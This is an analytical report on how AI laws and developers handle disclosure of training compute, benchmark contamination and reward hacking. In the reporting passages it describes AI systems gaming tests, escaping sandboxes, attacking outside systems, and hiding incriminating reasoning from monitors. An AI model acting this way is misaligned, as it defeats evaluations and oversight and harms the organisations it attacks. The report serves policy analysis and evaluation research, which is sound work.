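A firmer commitment covers one source of contamination, the leak through evaluators' questions that Zhang and colleagues described. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without express permission. They also may not normally delay the publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

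Before release, each signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report outlines the training method and data, gives all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and explains how the developer ran and scored each test. The developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, along with any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

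Five transcripts are too few for a reward-hacking audit. METR found hacks in 2.3% of GPT-5's attempts. At that rate, the chance that five random transcripts include at least one hack is

1 − 0.977⁵ = 0.11, or 11%.

The AI Office would need about 129 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a case of cheating. It can ask for more transcripts, and the developer must then provide a "sufficiently large number". The Office could use those to estimate a cheating rate itself, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities. A score on an ordinary coding or mathematics benchmark may have no bearing on systemic risk, and the Model Report would then include neither the score nor its transcripts.

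Signatories must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. For their most capable models, signatories generally update the report every six months. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The public version may therefore include a conclusion about risk but not the test results behind it.

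### The exemption for open models

Providers of open models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

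The reasoning behind the exemption works better for facts that anyone can check from the published model, such as its parameter count or its score on a new benchmark. The license conditions do not cover the training data, the token count or the rollouts, so outsiders still cannot check contamination, compute or cheating during training.

Eligibility for the exemption also depends on training compute, which an exempt provider no longer has to document. A model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's pretraining based on its active parameters, would be below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and could qualify. A provider that miscounted a model just above the threshold as below it would wrongly treat itself as exempt. The AI Office can still demand the information it needs to assess compliance, but would first need a reason to doubt the provider's count.

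### Summaries of training content

The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that every provider must publish, including providers of open models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The template's section on data processing therefore covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale. The commentary adds that the Commission will not audit the content itself, so officials will not search the data for benchmark questions.

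A detailed summary could still help outsiders look for contamination, but the published ones are vague. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, graded 38 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), giving mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most providers disclosed that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with each collection, so without the version nobody can check whether a test was online when the developer copied it. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires the domains.

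Coverage was also incomplete. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating made METR's time horizon unusable. OpenAI would not need a separate summary for Sol if the two models are legally the same. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, access a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

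The maximum fine for refusing to provide information about a general-purpose model is 3% of turnover, because Article 101 includes failure to answer a request among the violations that carry that maximum. Mondaq gives this figure, but Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The lower figure comes from Article 99, which applies to AI systems and not to general-purpose models.

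A regulation in force since August 10, 2026 lists what access to a model can include. The German text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) covers the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs. The Commission can demand all the access that the provider's own staff have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record its activity, so it could run a private benchmark without leaving the questions in the company's records. The list does not mention training data or rollouts. The Commission would have to use its general power to request information to search those, or argue that the list is only illustrative.

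The Office uses technical discussions with providers as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Whistleblowers may matter most for compute, since an employee would know if a company had left the rollouts out of its total.

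The first formal requests for information went out in late August, after several incidents that summer. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On September 1, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

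Reports differ on how the requests were divided. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports later figures from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data. Her figures fit the Commission's total better.

According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of press reports by the consultancy Nemko Digital, the safety requests cover protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, physical security, outside evaluators' access, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The copyright requests concern the missing summaries of training content. The Commission has not published the requests, and none of these accounts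 mentions compute, contamination or reward hacking. The questions about outside evaluators come closest to those topics, and Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange such evaluations.

Starting with security made sense after models had attacked real companies, but the Office also has limited capacity for technical checks. Christoph describes its unit for models with systemic risk as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

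### California and New York

California requires developers to publish information, whereas the EU relies mainly on confidential documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of models above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. The report must include the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

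Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add to their transparency reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework for managing these risks. A system card with the required information counts as a transparency report.

The required disclosures do not include the training compute figure, although it determines whether the law applies. Companies also publish system cards for smaller models, so the existence of a card does not show that a model passed 10²⁶ operations. The law does not require companies to disclose a reward-hacking rate or the rate of overlap between training data and benchmarks.

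Two other provisions might apply to severe cheating. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could include reporting a dangerous-capability score they knew was wrong. They must also report certain critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Such deception must be reported only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Editing a unit test to pass a coding task would not qualify. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

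A second California law, AB 2013, deals with training data and has no compute threshold. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a summary of their training datasets. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since 2022. The summary includes the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected the data, whether it used synthetic data, and how and why it cleaned or modified the data.

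The law defines training to include testing and validation. On a literal reading, a developer has to describe its test datasets too, but doesn't have to compare them with its other datasets. Decontamination is a kind of cleaning, so the summary could mention it without giving an overlap rate.

The AB 2013 filings from OpenAI and Anthropic describe their data only by broad category, such as public web content, licensed material, user data and synthetic data. An outsider could not tell from these categories whether a benchmark had leaked into the training data. The law does not require a compute figure, and the filings do not include one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

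New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the RAISE Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. These developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. New York will not require them to publish the compute figure either.

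### The US reporting rule of 2023

The federal government once came closer to collecting compute information directly. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Together, these reports would have let officials compare what a company trained with the hardware it had. The order did not require companies to publish a model's compute.

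In September 2024, the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal law has replaced the reporting duty.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its enforcement decree uses 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute as a criterion for extra safety duties. Companies with systems above that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but they do not have to publish the compute figure. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

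China has no comparable compute threshold in its main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023. Providers whose public services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labeling rules and how the algorithm works. Officials could use these inspections to examine benchmark contamination, but the measures mainly concern illegal content, personal data and intellectual property. They don't require providers to publicly disclose training compute, benchmark contamination or reward hacking.

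### The White House Accord and its auditors

US federal policy now relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. An order in June had already set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

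Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

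After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced dates for these steps, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

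The auditors determine whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. They do not have to verify a compute total, search training data for test questions or recalculate a benchmark score. The Accord also sets no detailed technical standards for their work, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's system for detecting reward hacking runs as designed without finding out how often it misses cases.

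The Accord partly covers reward hacking. The controls must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An agent that breaks out of a test environment to find an answer key clearly does this, but one that rewrites a unit test in its own working folder may not, since it already had access to the file. The commitment to monitor alignment during training is broader and could include searching rollouts for both kinds of behavior, if the companies write that into their minimum standards.

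The Accord has no penalties and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and the companies need not publish them. Biden obtained an earlier set of voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023, with mixed results. A year later, *MIT Technology Review* found that the companies had made some progress on red-teaming and security but had more to do on public reporting of what their systems could do, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Unlike the earlier promises, the Accord includes dates and outside auditors, but it does not promise public reports that readers could use to check either.

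| Instrument | Item | Recipient | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Compute, data, training and testing process, evaluation results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, except for qualifying open models |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Public | Yes |
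| Code of Practice, Model Documentation Form | Compute to two significant figures | AI Office, on request | No, but one way to meet a binding duty |
| Code of Practice, Model Documentation Form | Compute as an order of magnitude | National authorities, through the AI Office | No, but one way to meet a binding duty |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Evaluation results and at least five samples per relevant test | AI Office | No, but one way to meet a binding duty |
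| California SB 53 | Transparency report, with risk assessments from large developers | Public | Yes |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Public | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State government | From January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training activities, red-team results, size of computing clusters | Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
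| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management above 10²⁶ FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, with fines initially suspended |
| China's Interim Measures | Source, size and type of training data | Regulators, during inspections | Yes |
| White House Accord | Auditors' assessment of internal controls | Committee of the company's board | No |

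## What developers have published

No major law makes developers publish training compute, overlap rates or reward-hacking rates, so readers of system cards depend on what developers volunteer. Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index is the widest survey of what companies disclose. The December 2025 edition gave each of 13 companies up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it disclosed about its flagship model and its practices. The flagships included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

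### The Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates how much more secretive companies became. The index team changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies averaged about 49, so these four account for roughly half of the fall.

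Seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than 10 each. IBM and Writer gained, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's three years. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, so those companies received no points for anything they might have revealed on request.

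Nine indicators concern compute: the number of operations in the final training run, the total including research and experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, who supplied it, the energy, carbon and water used, and how the company divides its compute among its teams. The first two separate the released model's training from the failed attempts around it, a distinction that Casper and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about. Wan and colleagues found that training compute, training data and what happens after release were among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

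In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed total compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and electricity use of between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. It disclosed neither figure in 2025, when its flagship was Jamba-1.6, although it still had one of the three highest overall scores. The 2024 compute total was about a seventeenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so companies sometimes stop publishing compute figures even when they are far from the frontier.

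Three more indicators measure whether a company publishes the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Companies generally published many results, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. A new indicator measures whether a company tests for and discloses train-test overlap, and none of the 13 companies did so adequately. None of the 100 indicators covers reward hacking.

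Zhang and colleagues had found somewhat more reporting of overlap in 2024, when they examined 30 models and counted nine whose developers reported it. But four of the nine were counted because their developers had released the training data, which let others measure the overlap. Only the other five had published methods and statistics. The index is stricter, requiring developers to measure the overlap themselves, and it covers fewer of the small research groups that release their data.

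OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the share of questions in a series of exams that had leaked into the training data, along with the model's score after removing them. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave similar figures for a range of benchmarks and also stated the training compute for the largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Readers can check that figure by multiplying 6 by the 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens reported in the paper, which gives the same number.

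*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three 2025 model reports with the STREAM standard, but only for chemical and biological tests. STREAM includes little about training compute, benchmark contamination or reward hacking, so a report could do well in that comparison without disclosing any of them.

### Compute figures for individual models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with no account of what the reinforcement learning had cost. It then submitted the paper to *Nature*, which published a revised version that September after outside experts had reviewed it. The new version gives processor time for each stage after the base model:

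| Stage | H800 processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 excludes the cost of training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which had already taken about 2.8 million processor-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rate. The stages in the table add only about 5% to that $5.6 million, which itself leaves out earlier research and experiments.

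DeepSeek did not state a total in FLOP, but outsiders can work one out. Pretraining took 2.66 million of the base model's hours. At the H800's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, processors could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The parameter and token counts imply 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilization was about 35%. At the same utilization, the 147,000 later hours would add

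1.47 × 10⁵ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is probably too high, because utilization is usually lower in reinforcement learning. Either way, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek also listed the creation of fine-tuning data separately, which would help a regulator that counts synthetic data.

The Allen Institute published even more about Olmo 3. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the base model. The institute also reported that the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. Outsiders can check this against its training logs.

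The closed companies' cards contain nothing comparable. The training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives no parameter count, token count or processor-hours, so readers can't estimate training compute with either standard formula. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the type of processor, Google's own TPUs, but not how many were used or for how long. Anthropic described the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on that release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new Anthropic card at length, found no meaningful changes to the training section in the November card (thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

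### Disclosures outside the system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published other measures of their training outside their system cards. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki charted the pretraining progress of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer model among 2.1.

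These figures measure how well pretraining worked but not how much computation it took. OpenAI measured them on its internal codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and other companies' results on other text are not directly comparable. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and noted that companies rarely share such data.

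Kaplan said that most 2026 Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations. This is the closest a leading closed developer has come to disclosing training compute this year, but it doesn't give readers of a particular model's card a figure for that model. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that releasing even this much is a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how the company divides its compute, which the index also scores. Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of that compute went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Readers can compare such percentages over time, but they cannot calculate the amount of compute without the total.

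### What releases reveal about contamination

*Nature*'s reviewers asked DeepSeek whether R1 might have been trained on benchmark questions. In response, DeepSeek described its decontamination and added results on tests released after the model. It had deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test question or reference solution, which removed about six million pretraining texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that this method cannot catch paraphrases, so scores on benchmarks from before 2024 may still be inflated.

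DeepSeek's account is frank, but the six million figure is a count of training documents. DeepSeek did not publish the share of test items affected or a score on the uncontaminated items.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute searched its data for test items and also tried training the base model with random rewards. Unlike the Qwen models' benchmark scores, Olmo 3's did not rise, which was some evidence against contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues still found the ZebraLogic leak, but only because the institute had released the data, which exposed it to a criticism that closed developers avoid.

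Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes three filters. One looked for exact copies of test questions and answers, another for documents with many overlapping sequences of tokens, and the third for canary strings. Anthropic reported that some AIME questions had probably stayed in the training data despite the filters, and included an example in which the model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. It cautioned readers about the AIME score but did not estimate how much contamination may have raised it.

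OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra addresses the related problem of safety tests that resemble the training data. To measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the company used automated attackers to write the test prompts. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. If the model had only learned to recognize familiar attacks, it should have done worse on that half. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to clarify which tests it had built after training.

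In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because of "contamination concerns", OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that it was not relying only on memory. But each flaw is worth five percentage points, and the test remains private.

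Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has also practically reached the top of ExploitBench, so its score needs the same caution. So does Anthropic's test of rediscovering 1,829 already public flaws, in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model could have read about some of those flaws during training. Separate scores for flaws published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff would show how much that matters, without requiring new runs.

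### What releases reveal about reward hacking

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
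|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a clear disclosure that states the number of trials and gives results for several models. As with the rates from ImpossibleBench, however, readers cannot use these rates to correct an ordinary benchmark score. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

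Developers publish rates of reward hacking from training less often than rates from tests. One training figure appears in an agency's summary of the Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026). In coding environments that Anthropic considered at high risk of reward hacking, about 24% of training episodes contained signs that the model was aware of being graded but did not mention it, and 6% were actively exploitative. The summary does not make clear whether the 6% is a share of all these episodes or only of the 24%, in which case about 1.4% of the episodes were exploitative. Because these environments were high-risk, the rate for training as a whole was probably lower.

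OpenAI uses different categories in its Astra card. It measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result, so it comes close to reward hacking. Six days after publication, OpenAI rewrote that section of the card, adding examples and removing a chart that compared the measures because it had caused confusion.

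Both measures depend on the model writing down its thinking. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. A low rate of oversight gaming could therefore mean less gaming or less writing about it. A second result relies less on such admissions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. The card's summary gives that ratio but not the rates, and the flags cover much more than cheating on tests.

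Developers of open models have published less about reward hacking. DeepSeek described it but did not measure how often it happened. DeepSeek had to use a scoring model to reward answers to general questions, and it found that these rewards could keep rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. It therefore used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. The Allen Institute did not report a reward-hacking rate for Olmo 3, but it released intermediate versions of the model, which let Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how hacking increased during reinforcement learning.

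None of these disclosures corrects a headline score. Anthropic's BrowseComp revision for Claude Opus 4.6 did, and it remains unusual.

### Five releases compared

The following table compares the latest OpenAI and Anthropic cards described above with an older Google card and the two open releases. For the closed companies, it also includes relevant statements made outside the cards.

| Release | Training compute | Contamination | Reward hacking |
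|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | No figure in the training section; perplexity published separately | Jailbreak tests with unseen attackers; a newer test to replace a suspect one | Oversight gaming in written reasoning; relative number of misbehavior flags |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | No figure in the training section; a general statement about most 2026 models | Filters and a known leak described for the earlier Opus 4.5 | Rates of sandbox escape for five models |
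| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | Type of processor | No overlap rate | No rate |
| DeepSeek-R1 (*Nature* version, September 2025) | Processor-hours for each stage | Method, number of mathematics texts removed, and a warning about older tests | A description, with no rate |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute, 2025) | Parameters, tokens, hardware, time and logs | Method, a random-reward check and the full training data | No rate, but intermediate versions that others can test |

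Developers most commonly disclose something about contamination. Four of the five have published an account of it, but these accounts usually describe how the developer cleaned its data and seldom give the number of test items it found. Compute figures for particular models are the least common disclosure. Only the two open releases provide enough information to calculate one, and AI21 stopped publishing the figure after it had started.

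Reward hacking is the one subject on which the closed companies disclose more than the open ones. This is probably partly because they have larger safety teams and their agents have caused real incidents. Publishing a hacking rate also gives away little about how a company built its model, unlike publishing a compute total, which gives some indication of its methods and costs.

### Which companies disclose more

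Companies with open-weight flagship models vary widely in overall openness. In the index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average of about 35 for the eight companies with closed flagship models. Together, the five companies with open models averaged about 50.

The type of customer predicts the scores better. The top group, IBM, AI21 and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses, although Writer's flagship is closed. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies focused on business customers earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on the resources that go into a model, including data and compute. A bank or hospital may need this information for its own records and can refuse to buy a model without it, while a person using a free chatbot has no such leverage. However, this is a group of only four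 companies, and three of them also have less to hide from rivals because they do not compete for the most capable model.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than those that did not. Most of the difference came from information unrelated to compute or contamination, such as usage policies. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

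DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence for the effect of outside review, because the comparison involves one company and one model. Between the January and September versions of the R1 paper, DeepSeek added the training cost, the account of decontamination and the newer tests. By September, competitors had had eight months to study the weights, so the new information may have hurt DeepSeek less than it would have at launch. DeepSeek also chose to submit the paper, and few large developers have submitted a flagship model to journal review.

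Outside testing before release is more common, but the testers mainly examine how the model behaves. AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. As Mowshowitz notes, METR received an early version better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its findings do not exactly describe the model customers use.

Independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 because its safety filters sometimes blocked their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened every time on one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, so any score would have been the weaker model's. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic had introduced a new policy on retaining users' data.

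## The case for and against mandatory disclosure

Developers publish some of these facts and withhold others, so governments have to decide whether to compel the rest. The argument for a mandate has four premises:

1. People act on reported scores and compute thresholds.
2. Outsiders cannot recover the facts behind them.
3. A disclosure rule would supply those facts in a form people can use.
4. The benefits exceed the costs.

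Some supporters of more disclosure want it without a law. Zhang and colleagues call for a professional norm of reporting train-test overlap. They compare overlap rates to the confidence intervals that statisticians expect with any published result, and would let each developer choose its own method. Wan and colleagues come closer to supporting a mandate. They do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects companies are most opaque about, and think policy intervention deserves consideration.

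### Who relies on scores and thresholds

Compute totals matter because several laws base duties on them. Hooker objects that compute predicts risk too poorly to be used this way. Even if she is right, regulators need accurate totals for as long as the law uses them.

Test results may soon have legal consequences too. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants the criteria to eventually depend on capability rather than compute. A model whose score was inflated by leaked questions or cheating could then fall under the rules by mistake.

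Published scores may matter little for ordinary business software, because serious customers test models on their own work, but few customers can test whether a model is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity. Anthropic described a "zero to one" moment in its models' ability to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden text. Transluce, a research lab, then found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" some broken exercises by producing memorized or invented answers.

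### What outsiders can find out for themselves

The second premise is stronger for some facts than for others. Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of four, and no outside test can prove that a model is free of contamination. But outsiders have measured cheating in released models without the developers' help, so for reward hacking the premise applies mainly to what happened during training, since only the developer has those rollouts.

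One objection to mandatory disclosure is that fresh tests make the training data irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues see fresh and private tests as complements to disclosure, because public tests will remain the industry standard and new tests soon stop being new. A large gap between a model's scores on public and fresh tests could also reveal that its developer had understated the overlap between the training data and the public tests.

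Without the underlying facts, disputes can go on indefinitely. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, some people accused the company of cheating, which it denied. Zhang and colleagues cite the case as an accusation that outsiders find hard to verify.

### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

If disclosure is valuable, we might expect developers with good results to volunteer it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove any true claim will reveal everything, because buyers treat silence as bad news. This result is known as unraveling.

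Suppose developers A and B each report a score of 70% on a 500-item test. Developer A discloses that 12% of the items, or 60, were in its training data and that its model got 54 of those right, so its score on the clean items is 296 out of 440, or 67%. Developer B trained on 40% of the items, or 200, but doesn't disclose this. Its model got 180 of those right, so its clean score is 170 out of 300, or 57%. A has the better model, but a casual reader would see equal scores and think only A's was contaminated.

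Grossman and Milgrom assume more alert readers. Suppose these readers know that overlap rates are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. If no developer published its rate, readers would assume the average, 20%, so developers below 20% would gain by publishing. Silence would then suggest a rate between 20% and 40%, or 30% on average, and developers below 30% would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the highest rates stay silent. Readers would then see A's 12% as a good result and infer from B's silence that its rate is among the highest.

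Costs stop this process early. Publishing takes staff time and may help competitors. Suppose it hurts a developer as much as if readers thought its overlap were 15 points higher. If developers with more than t percent overlap stay silent, readers assume the average of t and 40. The developer at the cutoff gains nothing either way when

(t + 40) / 2 = t + 15,

which gives t = 10. Developer A, with 12%, now keeps quiet as well. At a cost of 20 points, nobody publishes.

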